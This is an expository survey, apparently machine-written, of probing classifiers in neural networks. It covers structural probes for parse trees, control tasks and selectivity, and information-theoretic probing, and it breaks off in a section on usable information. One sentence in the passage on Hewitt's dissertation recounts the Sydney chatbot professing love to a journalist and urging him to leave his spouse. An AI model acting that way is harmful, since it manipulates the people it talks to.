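# Probes for Syntax in Language Models and for Repairing Perception in Reinforcement Learning Agents

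## What probes are and the questions they are asked

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a property of an input from the internal activations of a larger neural network. If the probe predicts well on inputs outside its training data, the activations contain information about that property in a form the probe can extract. In much of the work on probes, researchers test whether a language model that has only learned to predict words also represents how the words of a sentence fit together grammatically. In a smaller body of work, they probe agents, which are programs that choose actions in an environment, to test whether the agents' activations represent things like a nearby car.

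### Training a probe

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, combines them using weights set during training, and usually passes the results through a simple non-linear function. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations. Together, the activations for one input form a vector, which is the representation of the input at that layer. In a language model, every word of a sentence has its own representation at every layer, often of around a thousand numbers. These numbers need not mean anything individually to a human reader.

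To train a probe, a researcher freezes the network's weights, runs the network on labeled inputs, and stores each representation with its label. For a part-of-speech probe, one pair might be the vector for *walk* in a particular sentence and the label "verb". She then fits the probe to most of the pairs and measures its accuracy on the rest.

Belinkov (2021) describes probing with two functions in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method. The network *f* maps an input *x* to an output, and *f_l(x)* is the representation at layer *l*. The probe *g* maps *f_l(x)* to a predicted property *z*. The probe's score therefore depends on the probe and its labelled data as well as on the network and its training data. A score of 87.8, Belinkov's example, can be judged high or low only by comparison with another score, such as that from always guessing the most common label or that of a probe on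 a randomised copy of the network.

According to Belinkov, the earliest studies of this kind date from 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on word vectors. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, developed the idea for image networks. They trained a separate linear classifier at each of many layers to predict the same classes as the network, and compared these probes to thermometers that measure temperature in many places at once without affecting it.

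Alain and Bengio wanted to explain why probes do better at deeper layers even though those layers have no more information about the input. Each layer works only from the output of earlier layers, so information can be lost along the way but never gained. Yet in ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes, a probe on the raw input got 99 percent of held-out images wrong, and the error fell almost steadily through the sixteen blocks they probed, to 31 percent at the last. They compare a photograph of a lion with a hex dump, a printout of raw bytes. The hex dump holds more information, but a person could recognize the danger in time only from the photograph. Similarly, deeper layers discard information and leave the rest in a more convenient form, and a linear probe measures that convenience.

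### Linear and non-linear probes

Alain and Bengio's linear probes compute softmax(*Wh* + *b*), where *h* is the representation. For each possible label, the probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and adds a constant, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. A non-linear probe adds at least one hidden layer. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write the simplest version as softmax(*W*₂ ReLU(*W*₁*h*)), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The hidden layer lets the probe detect properties that no weighted sum can express, such as whether exactly one of two activations is high.

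Probes are usually linear, partly because fitting a linear probe is a convex problem. Training cannot get stuck in a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so a poor score is unlikely to come from bad luck in training. The more important reason is that a linear probe can compute little itself. Hewitt and Liang observe that a flexible enough probe, given plenty of labelled examples, can learn any task from a representation that keeps all the information in the input. Such a probe could score well on grammar even if the network had only copied the sentence. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) points out that larger probes also need more labelled examples.

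One argument for more complex probes is that a linear probe would miss a useful property that the network stored non-linearly. Pimentel and colleagues, whose argument Belinkov summarises, hold that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information a representation contains. Much of this disagreement goes away if we distinguish the amount of information from its accessibility, since a complex probe is better for measuring the amount and a simple one for measuring accessibility. A linear probe's failure does not prove that the property is absent, because the network could still store it in another form.

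### A parse tree and a nearby car

Linguists describe the grammar of a sentence with a parse tree. The relevant kind here, a dependency tree, links each word to the word it depends on. John Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example *The chef who went to the store was out of food*. The subject, *chef*, links directly to *was*. The word *store* is next to *was* in the sentence but four links away in the tree, through *to*, *went* and *chef*. The tree therefore shows that the chef, not the store, is out of food, even though the sentence contains the string "the store was out of food".

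A language model is trained to predict words and is never given this tree, though the tree could help it predict. Hewitt's post compares two continuations of the story. In one, the chef stocks up on ingredients and returns to the restaurant; in the other, the chef finds no food and goes to the next store. The first is much likelier, but only if the opening sentence is read correctly. This gives some reason to expect trees in the model's representations, and in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) used a linear probe to look for them.

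A reinforcement learning agent learns instead from a reward, which *Part 1*, an introductory tutorial from the AI company OpenAI, describes as a number for how good or bad the current state of the world is. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, which may show only part of the world, and takes an action. Its policy is the function that turns observations into actions, and training adjusts the policy to collect more reward. In the traffic simulation in *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior* (Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues, 2022), for example, a car observes its own location and which of the eight grid cells around it are occupied. It can go or stop, and it is rewarded for crossing an intersection safely.

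A parse tree and the fact "there is a car beside me" are the same kind of target for a probe. Neither is labeled in the network's training, but representing the parse tree would help a language model predict words, and representing the car would help a driving agent avoid crashes. The probe's labels come from large collections of sentences that linguists have parsed by hand, and from a simulator's record of where every car is.

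The parallel is limited because a sentence can have two correct trees, as *The girl saw the boy with the telescope* does, whereas a car is either there or not. A blocked view can leave the car out of an observation, so an agent can have a perceptual fault, which is a mismatch between the true state of the world and what the agent's representation encodes about that state.

Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, altered a language model's representations until a syntactic probe's output matched a chosen parse, then ran the rest of the model to see whether its predictions changed. A year later, Tucker and colleagues applied the same procedure to reinforcement learning agents to restore information the agents had failed to perceive.

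### Four separate questions

Discussions of probes often run together questions that need different evidence:

1. Is the property decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it from the representation?
2. Did the probe find the property in the representation, or did it learn to work the property out?
3. Does the network use the property in producing its output?
4. When the network has the property wrong, does correcting it correct the behaviour?

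High accuracy on held-out data shows only that the property can be decoded, which doesn't prove that the network has learned anything. Alain and Bengio put probes on a small network for recognising handwritten digits before training it, and the probes' error still fell from 8 percent to 2 percent across layers with random weights.

High accuracy also doesn't show whether the skill lies in the model's representations or in the probe. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes how a probe could reach high accuracy mostly by memorising that the vector for *walk* goes with the label "verb", and likewise for every other common word, without using any information about the word's role in the sentence.

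It is harder to establish whether the network uses the property, because researchers train the probe separately and its output does not affect the network's. Tucker, Qian and Levy point out that sentences themselves contain syntactic information, so finding it in representations of sentences does not imply that the model relies on it. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy built training data where every example had the same value of some linguistic property, so tracking it could not help the network with its task. Probes could still learn to predict the property. Evidence of use has to come from an intervention, in which researchers change the representation, run the rest of the network as usual, and compare the outputs.

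A successful intervention shows that the network's output depends on the activations the researcher altered, but the new behaviour may be no better than the old. For example, a self-driving car might brake for a vehicle it had previously missed and then never start moving again. Testing whether an intervention repairs the network requires a known fault and a measure of success at the whole task.

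### Repair as a standard of understanding

Hewitt's Stanford dissertation, *Understanding Language Models Through Discovery and by Design* (2024), gives a reason to take repair seriously as a test of understanding. Its preface describes two perspectives on what it means to understand a system. The first is "blue sky exploration", in which researchers observe a system's behaviour and components and form hypotheses about its nature. Critics of this approach ask what the knowledge is for. The second is "ability to repair as understanding", in which someone who understands a system can trace a problem to particular malfunctioning components, as a mechanic or a doctor would, and fix them without harming the rest.

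Hewitt's model case is the Intel Pentium processor of the 1990s. Some units gave wrong answers to certain divisions, and engineers traced the error to one faulty component, a programmable logic array. Correcting the array fixed the division without slowing the processor or breaking anything else. He contrasts this with Microsoft's Sydney chatbot, which professed love for a journalist and urged him to leave his spouse. Microsoft could retrain the model to make such behaviour less common, but it could not identify a faulty component, and retraining might change other behaviour or fail to remove the fault.

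He argues that long-term progress needs both perspectives, not repair alone, and writes that he often changed his mind about which was more valuable. His work on probes is in the exploratory half of the dissertation. That placement fits what Belinkov found in 2021, when there were few cases in which probing experiments had led to better models. Alain and Bengio had shown, though, that probes could help diagnose problems. They built a 128-layer network with a connection that bypassed its first half. The network became trainable, but their probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the bypassed layers.

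Using a probe to correct an agent's perception comes closer to Hewitt's standard, since it targets one piece of information and leaves the agent's weights unchanged. It still falls short of what Intel did, which was to correct the part that produced the errors. Editing a representation supplies the right value only once, so an agent whose view remains blocked will need the edit again at the next time step.

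## Reading parse trees from word representations

Hewitt and Manning compared a parse tree with a model's word vectors by looking at the distances between words in each. The distance between two words in a tree is the number of links on the path between them. The distances between all pairs of words are enough to redraw the tree, by linking every pair at distance 1. So if the distances between a model's word vectors matched those in the tree, the vectors would encode the whole tree.

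The distances between the raw vectors are unlikely to match those in the parse tree, because the vectors also hold information about meaning, spelling and much else. Hewitt and Manning therefore looked for a linear transformation of the vectors that would make the distances match, which they called a structural probe.

### From vectors to a tree

The probe consists of one matrix, *B*. A word's representation *h* has *m* numbers, 1,024 in the largest models they tested, and *Bh* has *k* numbers, each a weighted sum of the *m*. For words *i* and *j*, the predicted tree distance is

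‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖²

To compute it, subtract one vector from the other, multiply the result by *B*, square each of the *k* resulting numbers, and add the squares. A well-chosen *B* shrinks directions unrelated to syntax and stretches those related to it.

If *d*(*i*, *j*) is the distance in the hand-parsed tree and *n* is the number of words in the sentence, the training loss for that sentence is

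(1/*n*²) Σᵢ,ⱼ | *d*(*i*, *j*) − ‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖² |

Each term is the size of the error on one pair of words. Long sentences have many more pairs than short ones, so dividing by *n*² keeps them from dominating the total. Hewitt and Manning add up the losses of all the training sentences and adjust *B* by gradient descent to minimize the sum. Because the same *B* is used for every sentence, the probe can do well on new sentences only if the model arranges words in a consistent way.

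The predicted parse tree is the minimum spanning tree of the predicted distances, which is the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. One way to build it is to go through the pairs of words from closest to furthest and link each pair, unless earlier links already connect them. The undirected unlabeled attachment score (UUAS) is the share of the hand-drawn tree's links that the predicted tree recovers, ignoring punctuation and the links' direction and type.

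### A worked example

In *The dog chased the cat*, the verb *chased* is the root of the tree. *Dog* and *cat* both depend on *chased*, and each *the* depends on its noun. Suppose that multiplying by *B* puts *chased* at the origin, and that each of the four links is a step of length 1 in a direction of its own, perpendicular to the other three. Call the directions e₁ to e₄. The words then have these positions and squared distances:

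| Word | Position | Squared length | to *The* | to *dog* | to *chased* | to *the* | to *cat* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The* | e₁ + e₃ | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| *dog* | e₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| *chased* | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| *the* | e₂ + e₄ | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| *cat* | e₂ | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The squared distance between any two words equals the number of links between them in the tree. For example, the path from *The* to *cat* runs through *dog* and *chased* in three links, and the difference between the two words' vectors is e₁ + e₃ − e₂, whose squared length is 3. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of perpendicular steps add up, so each link on the path contributes exactly 1.

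A real probe gives noisier distances. Suppose it predicts 0.8 for *the*–*cat*, 0.9 for *The*–*dog*, 1.2 for *dog*–*chased*, 1.3 for *chased*–*the* and 1.6 for *chased*–*cat*, with every other pair further apart. We link the pairs in order, starting with the smallest distance, and the first four links connect all five words. We leave out the correct link from *chased* to *cat* because it would close a loop. The tree contains three of the four true links, so the UUAS is 75 percent.

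Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better in practice than plain ones, but left the reason for future work. Coenen and colleagues later offered a theoretical reason based on how trees fit into ordinary space. Plain distances fail as soon as we add a word. In *The dog chased the cat yesterday*, the words *dog*, *cat* and *yesterday* all depend on *chased*, so each should be at distance 1 from it and at distance 2 from the other two. With plain distances, *dog* and *cat* have to sit on opposite sides of *chased* on a straight line. *Yesterday* also has to be opposite *dog*, which puts it at the same point as *cat*. With squared distances, we can place *yesterday* in a new direction, e₅.

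### The depth probe

The distances do not show which of two linked words depends on the other. To determine this, Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe to predict a word's depth, the number of links between it and the root. This probe has its own matrix *B* and uses the squared length ‖*Bh*‖² instead of a squared distance. The deeper of two linked words is the dependent, and the word with the smallest predicted depth is the root.

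In the worked example, the same positions give both distances and depths, as the column of squared lengths shows. *Dog* has depth 1 and *The* has depth 2, so *The* depends on *dog*. In a real model, the same positions may not give both, and Hewitt and Manning fitted separate matrices for distances and depths.

### The scores of 2019

They tested two leading language models of the time, the recurrent network ELMo and the transformer BERT, on Wall Street Journal sentences from the hand-parsed Penn Treebank. The table gives the better-scoring layers and three baselines. The correlation is between true and predicted distances, and the last column gives the share of sentences in which the depth probe found the root.

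| Representation | UUAS | Distance correlation | Root found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 |
| ELMo word vectors passed through a random layer | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 |
| Left-to-right chain | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| ELMo word vectors without context | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 |

The chain links each word to the next without using any model. Its score implies that roughly half the links in these sentences join neighbouring words, so a UUAS of 50 is easy to get. The word vectors without context score far lower, because they contain no information about a word's position in the sentence. The depth probe can still find the root from them more than half the time, probably because the root is usually a verb.

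The random layer is the most informative baseline. It is the same size as ELMo's first layer but untrained, so the 17-point difference between them comes from what ELMo learned. Hewitt and Manning inspected the trees from the random layer and found mostly simple departures from the chain. This is good evidence that the probe cannot learn to parse from every representation that mixes a word with its neighbours. It does not show how much the probe memorises, which is a concern because *B* has 1,024 rows and columns, or about a million adjustable numbers. Measuring memorisation requires a separate selectivity test, which compares a probe's accuracy on the real task with its accuracy on random labels.

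They also varied *k*, the number of dimensions in the transformed space. UUAS stopped improving beyond 64 or 128 dimensions, although the models' own vectors had 768 or 1,024. This kind of syntax therefore seems to occupy a small part of the representation. An exact fit like the one above uses one direction per link, so a 50-word sentence would need 49 directions. All three models needed about the same number of dimensions, which Hewitt and Manning found curious but did not explain.

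### Is an ordinary parser a better probe?

In *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) asked why a syntax probe should need a new design when researchers had been building parsers for decades. They changed only the loss in Hewitt and Manning's probe, replacing it with the loss used by the structured perceptron, a standard parser. The matrix and distance function stayed the same, so both probes had the same number of adjustable parameters.

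This loss is zero when the minimum spanning tree matches the correct tree, even if the distances are far from their true values. With the noisy distances from the worked example, the links of the correct tree add up to 0.8 + 0.9 + 1.2 + 1.6 = 4.5, and those of the minimum spanning tree add up to 4.2. The loss is the difference, 0.3, and training reduces it by pulling *chased* and *cat* together or pushing *chased* and *the* apart. Even when the trees match, the structural probe's loss would still penalise an error in any of the ten pairwise distances.

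Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained the parser and the structural probe on the last layer of multilingual BERT in nine languages. The parser had the higher UUAS in seven of them, with a lead of 11.1 points in English. The structural probe had the higher correlation between true and predicted distances in all nine. This did not surprise the researchers, since each method did best on the measure closest to its own training. The parser can succeed by marking each pair of words as near or far, which is enough to find the tree but gives poor distances. When they recomputed the distances from each method's predicted tree, the average difference in correlation shrank to 0.0006, in the parser's favour. They tentatively recommended UUAS and argued that anyone who proposes a new measure should have to justify it.

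Hewitt and Manning had already answered a similar point from their reviewers, who suggested probing only for which word depends on which. They agreed that a more powerful probe would almost certainly parse better, but they wanted to test "an extremely strict notion" of syntactic knowledge, in which every pair of words has the right distance as a property of the whole space. Under that hypothesis, the distance between *The* and *cat* matters as much as the link between *dog* and *chased*.

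Which design is better depends on the claim. The parser is better for testing whether a linear map can recover the tree, and its results suggest that structural probes underestimate how much of the tree the representations contain. UUAS alone cannot support the stronger claim that the space has the geometry of a tree, because distances that only distinguish near from far can also produce a high UUAS. That claim also needs high distance correlations, and those for ELMo and BERT were high but far from perfect.

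### The choice of grammatical scheme

A probe's score also depends on the annotation scheme used for the trees it has to match. Linguists disagree about how to link some words, especially grammatical ones like prepositions and auxiliary verbs. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, by Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues, compares two schemes on the same sentences. Universal Dependencies (UD) links content words directly. In *the dog has chased the cat from the room*, it links *room* to *chased* and then *from* to *room*. Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) gives grammatical words a larger role, so it links *from* to *chased* and then *room* to *from*. A probe that recovers the link between *chased* and *room* is therefore right under UD but wrong under SUD.

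They tested multilingual BERT and single-language versions of ELMo in 13 languages. To get directed trees, they combined the distance and depth probes, allowing links only from a shallower word to a deeper one. BERT's score averaged 3 points higher under UD at layer 7, and 4 points higher when the probe could use a weighted average of all layers. The gap exceeded 10 points in Italian and Japanese, but Basque and Turkish scored lower under UD in some layers.

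The study's title suggests that the models prefer UD, but the gap may come partly from the probe. SUD trees are taller, meaning the longest path down from the root has more links. Across languages, the increase in height from UD to SUD correlated with UD's advantage (correlation 0.82). Full parsers scored about the same when trained on UD (89.9) and SUD (89.6), so SUD trees are not harder to learn in general, but they do seem harder to read off with a structural probe. It is difficult to tell from these results whether this is because the models represent sentences in a UD-like way or because the probe works poorly on tall trees.

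Hewitt and Manning expected some disagreement of this kind. They thought distances had the advantage of letting a representation differ from the linguists on a few disputed heads while keeping roughly the same overall structure. That is plausible for the distance correlation, but UUAS counts each disputed link as an error.

### Orthogonal and polar probes

In an ordinary structural probe, *B* both rotates and stretches the space, so it is hard to say which dimensions matter. Limisiewicz and Mareček, in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (2020), split *B* into an orthogonal matrix, which changes the directions of the axes without changing any lengths, and a scaling vector, which multiplies each dimension by its own number. The size of that number shows how relevant the dimension is to the property. They could also train one orthogonal matrix for several properties together,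 with a separate scaling vector for each, and see which dimensions mattered for depth and which for distance. Splitting ordinary probes after training would not allow this comparison, because separately trained probes decompose into different orthogonal matrices, and their dimensions do not correspond.

Structural probes also leave out the type of each link. They find that *cat* and *chases* are connected, but cannot distinguish *The cat chases the mouse* from *The mouse chases the cat*. To recover link types, *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) also uses the angles between links. Its polar probe is still one matrix, but its loss adds a second term to the structural probe's distance term, with ten times the weight. For any two links in the training data, the second term pushes the cosine of the angle between them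 towards 1 if they have the same type and towards 0 otherwise. Subject links should then be parallel to one another and perpendicular to object links.

After training, they average the links of each type to get a typical direction. They give each new link the type whose direction it fits best, forwards or backwards, and use which way it points to identify the head word.

The two terms of the loss can conflict, as the worked example shows. *The*–*dog* and *the*–*cat* both join an article to a noun, but they point in the perpendicular directions e₃ and e₄. Using e₃ for both would make them parallel, but it would also reduce the squared distance between the two articles from 4 to 2, so the distances would no longer be exact. The minimum spanning tree would stay the same because the four true links would still be the shortest. This fits Diego-Simón and colleagues' finding that the polar probe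 neither raised nor lowered the UUAS.

They measured the gain with the labelled attachment score, the share of links whose connection, direction and type are all correct. At layer 16, the polar probe scored 70.2 on BERT-large, 62.9 on Llama-2-7B and 60.6 on Mistral-7B. In Llama-2, its score was about 90 percent higher than the structural probe's across layers. On a randomly initialised model, it did no better than chance at telling whether two links had the same type. The polar probe worked best with 128 dimensions, close to the number Hewitt and Manning found for the undirected tree.

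The method shares two limits with the structural probe. Diego-Simón and colleagues tested it only on English, and because training requires finished parse trees, it can recover only a structure that linguists have already described.

Other variants use non-linear maps or curved spaces, or track how the tree develops across the network's layers. *Derivational Probing* (Someya, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) tracked each part of the tree this way and found that BERT builds it from the bottom up, forming small groups of words before the larger structure that joins them.

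### Results on newer models

Chen and Chin (2026) report the largest recent set of scores in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*. They trained structural probes on 13 models from the Gemma-3, Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. At each model's best layer, the UUAS was between 56 and 67 percent. As in the older models, the best layers were in the middle of the network.

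These scores can't be fairly compared with BERT-large's much higher 82.5 from 2019, because Chen and Chin used web text instead of newspaper text and UD instead of an older scheme. Diego-Simón and colleagues provide a closer comparison, because they took their sentences from the same web treebank as Chen and Chin. BERT-large's labelled score there was 70.2, and its UUAS must have been at least as high, because a link with the right type and direction is also a correct undirected link. So a 2018 model with 340 million parameters seems to do better on this test than models many times its size.

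One likely reason is that BERT computes each word's representation from the whole sentence, while the newer models, which predict the next word, use only that word and those before it. Their representation of *The*, for example, is computed without *dog*. A low UUAS may therefore reflect where in the sentence the information becomes available more than how well the model handles grammar. Chen and Chin also cite a comparison of 32 models in which probe accuracy did not predict performance on grammatical tests.

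Probes recover some types of link much better than others, which an overall UUAS does not show. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) scored probes separately on 42 grammatical relations in five models, from BERT-base to the six-billion-parameter GPT-J. The probes did best on fixed expressions and on the auxiliary verbs of passive clauses. They did worst on links between clauses, such as the link between *burned* and *forgot* in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". How often a relation occurred did not explain the ranking.

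In BERT-base, three measurements accounted for about 74 percent of the variation between relations in how many links the probe recovered. Two describe the usual distance between linked words, which matters because structural probes tend to link nearby words, as *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) showed. The third is the variety of words that can be the head of the relation, counting similar words as less varied. The probe recovered fewer links for relations with more varied heads.

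Vigneaux and colleagues take this as a sign of limited abstraction. A fully abstract representation of "object of a verb" would be the same for every verb, and the choice of verb would not affect the score. Their evidence supports this reading, though a single linear map might also do worse on varied heads because of its own limitations. They trained only one probe at each point in the network, so they could not measure how much the scores vary between training runs.

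### What a recovered tree leaves open

Structural probes have recovered much of the parse tree from every trained model discussed here, and the probe alone is unlikely to explain this, given the baseline results. A large part of the tree can therefore be recovered linearly from the representations.

The models may also represent distinctions that the trees leave out. Chen and Chin compared questions like *What did she see him eat?*, *What did she expect him to eat?* and *What did she think he ate?* In all three, one link joins the pronoun to the last verb, so a probe that captured only the UD tree should give the same distance each time. In all 13 models, at most layers, the distance was larger with *him to eat* than with *him eat*, and smaller with *he ate*. The extra word *to* could explain the increase, but not the decrease.

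Chen and Chin favour an explanation from the linguistic theory of phases, in which a clause with a tensed verb forms a unit that holds its words together. The pronoun *he* also agrees with the tensed verb *ate*, which could have the same effect. To rule this out, Chen and Chin kept the sentence the same but replaced the model's internal representation of the main verb, for example swapping the representation of *expect* for that of *think*. In 8 of the 13 models, the distances they measured all shifted in the predicted directions.

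That experiment shows that one representation influences others in the network. Chen and Chin leave open whether the models' behaviour relies on the structure. Vigneaux and colleagues likewise write that nobody has yet proved that a model uses the syntax a structural probe detects.

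## Control tasks and what a probe's accuracy measures

A flexible enough probe can learn to parse from any representation that preserves the sentence, so its accuracy may depend little on what the network learned. Hewitt and Liang proposed a test for this in 2019, which started a dispute about what probes measure.

### Random labels that only a probe can learn

Their test, a control task, gives a probe labels that have nothing to do with language. For part-of-speech tagging, they randomly assign each word type (all occurrences of *dog* are one type) one of the 45 tags, with common tags more likely. Every *dog* might then be labelled a preposition. The language model cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word from its vector and memorising its label during training. Memorising doesn't help with words that were not in the training data, which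 limits the score a probe can reach.

The control task for dependency links has to work in sentences of any length, so each word type is randomly assigned one of three rules: link to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last word. In *the dog chased the cat*, suppose *the* is assigned "last", *dog* is assigned "itself" and *chased* is assigned "first". Then both copies of *the* link to *cat*, *dog* links to itself, and *chased* links to the first *the*.

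Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on the first layer of ELMo. For links, they compared a bilinear probe with probes that have hidden layers. The bilinear probe scores each possible head with one matrix applied to the pair of vectors.

| Task | Probe | Real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags | Linear, default settings | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
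| Tags | Linear, matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Tags | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Tags | The same with 0.4 dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Tags | One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Links | Bilinear, default settings | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Links | Bilinear, 0.4 dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| Links | One hidden layer, default settings | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
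| Links | One hidden layer, weight decay 0.1 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |

Adding a hidden layer to the tagging probe raised its accuracy by 0.1 points on real tags and by 21.6 points on the control task. The gain on real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo stores part of speech in a non-linear form. For links, a hidden layer raised accuracy by 3.3 points, but the probe then predicted random links slightly better than real ones.

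Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely reduced accuracy on real tags and made memorising much harder. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, helped most with links. Training on fewer sentences raised selectivity for tagging but reduced real accuracy on links. Dropout, which switches off random activations during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes at the time. It slightly lowered the selectivity of tagging probes with hidden layers but raised that of the bilinear probe. The paper's text gives the bilinear probe's selectivity as 16.7, as if with default settings, but the results table lists 6.6 for those settings and 16.7 with dropout. Tucker and colleagues later used dropout to help with interventions.

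No restraint worked over a wide range of settings, so a researcher who wants a selective probe with a hidden layer has to search for settings that produce one. Selectivity also measures only a probe's ability to memorise. A probe that can learn a random tag for nearly every word may still predict real tags without relying on memorisation.

### Two cases where accuracy misleads

Hewitt and Liang's best argument for selectivity is a comparison of two representations. With a hidden-layer probe, ELMo's second layer scored 97.0 on part-of-speech tagging, and an untrained network run on the same word vectors scored 97.1. Accuracy alone gives no evidence that the second layer learned anything about parts of speech, but its selectivity was 8.8, against 1.6 for the untrained network. They suggest that the untrained network leaves each word easy to identify, and the probe gets the tag from the word.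 The trained layer makes words harder to identify, so an equally good score has to depend more on what the layer learned.

Hewitt and Liang also looked at individual errors. The more flexible hidden-layer probe often tagged a singular name as plural when the word ended in *s*, as with *Systems* in *Environmental Systems Co.* The linear probe made this mistake much less often. They guess that the hidden-layer probe combined two clues, "looks plural" and "is a name", into a category that ELMo may not represent. But the hidden-layer probe was better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases like *rental equipment*.

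### The argument that the sentence already holds the syntax

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the choice between finding syntax and learning it. They define probing as estimating mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If *T* is a word's tag and *R* is its representation, then

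I(*T*; *R*) = H(*T*) − H(*T* | *R*)

H(*T*) is the uncertainty about the tag before seeing the representation, in bits, and H(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody knows H(*T* | *R*) exactly, but a probe gives an upper limit. Take the probability that the probe assigns to the correct tag, take its negative logarithm, and average over all words. This average, the cross-entropy H_q(*T* | *R*), can't be below the true remaining uncertainty, so

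I(*T*; *R*) ≥ H(*T*) − H_q(*T* | *R*)

For English tags and multilingual BERT, they estimated 3.61 bits of uncertainty about the tag before probing and 0.23 bits after. The representation therefore holds at least 3.38 bits of information about the tag. A weaker probe, with a cross-entropy of 0.5 bits, would show only that it holds at least 3.11 bits. By this definition, the best probe is the one that predicts best on new data, regardless of size, and restricting the probe only loosens the estimate.

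The same definition leads to a more troubling result. Let *S* be the sentence and BERT(*S*) its sequence of vectors. If different sentences always get different vectors, there is an inverse function, BERT⁻¹, that turns the vectors back into the sentence. Then

I(*T*; *S*) ≥ I(*T*; BERT(*S*)) ≥ I(*T*; BERT⁻¹(BERT(*S*))) = I(*T*; *S*)

Both inequalities follow from the data-processing inequality, a theorem that computing something from data cannot add information about anything else. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence, so they hold no more information about the sentence's tags than the sentence does. The recovered sentence is computed from the vectors, so it holds no more than they do. The chain begins and ends with the same quantity, so all its terms are equal.

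The argument also applies to parse trees. If a network gives different sentences different vectors, as BERT does, its vectors hold exactly as much information about a sentence's tree as the sentence does, even if the network is untrained. On this view, whether the model encodes syntax is the wrong question, because the answer is known before any experiment. A perfect probe would measure how well English sentences determine their parse trees, which is a property of English rather than of the model.

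Later work supports the assumption that sentences keep distinct vectors. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves it for decoder-only transformers, which compute each vector from the current and earlier words. If the starting weights are chosen at random, the probability that two different texts share a final vector after training is zero. The researchers also compared the vectors of 100,000 texts, about five billion pairs, in six language models and found no match. Their proof doesn't cover BERT, which also uses later words, but Pimentel and colleagues' assumption looks safe for most current language models.

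### Control functions

Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks themselves. A real word can be ambiguous, as *love* can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives each word the same label everywhere. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table with no learned parameters, which returns the label seen in training and guesses the most common label for new words. Choosing probes by selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, although learning a language involves a lot of memorising. They also interpret the plural-name errors differently. They think simple probes are more misleading, because the flexible probe made fewer errors overall.

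Their alternative keeps the real labels and degrades the representation. A control function *c* takes a word's contextual vector and replaces it with a vector that depends only on the word. The gain from context is

G = I(*T*; *R*) − I(*T*; *c*(*R*)) = H(*T* | *c*(*R*)) − H(*T* | *R*)

They estimated this in eleven languages, training 50 probes for each estimate and keeping the best. Their stronger control used fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context. For tagging, multilingual BERT beat fastText in only five of the languages. The gain in English was 0.16 bits, or 4.4 percent of the initial uncertainty. The largest gain was 8.8 percent, in Korean. In naming the type of a dependency link, BERT did better in all eleven, with gains from 1.2 percent in Turkish to 12.2 percent in English.

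The measured tagging gain was negative in six languages, reaching −4.2 percent in Turkish, although by the data-processing inequality the true gain can't be below zero. Pimentel and colleagues explain that the probes could not learn the mapping from BERT's vectors well enough with the available data. This is a serious problem for treating probe scores as amounts of information, because by their own theorem the information was present, and only the probes' ability to extract it varied. They acknowledge this and call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction, but don't attempt one.

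### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) had given such a definition a few months earlier. It starts with the example of intercepted messages in code. The encrypted messages are almost useless to anyone without unlimited computing power, but by Shannon's definition they reveal as much about the enemy's plans as the decrypted text, because someone with that power could decrypt them.

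Their definition therefore names the observer. Let *V* be a set of allowed prediction functions, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty about *Y* given *X* is the lowest average loss that any function in the set can achieve:

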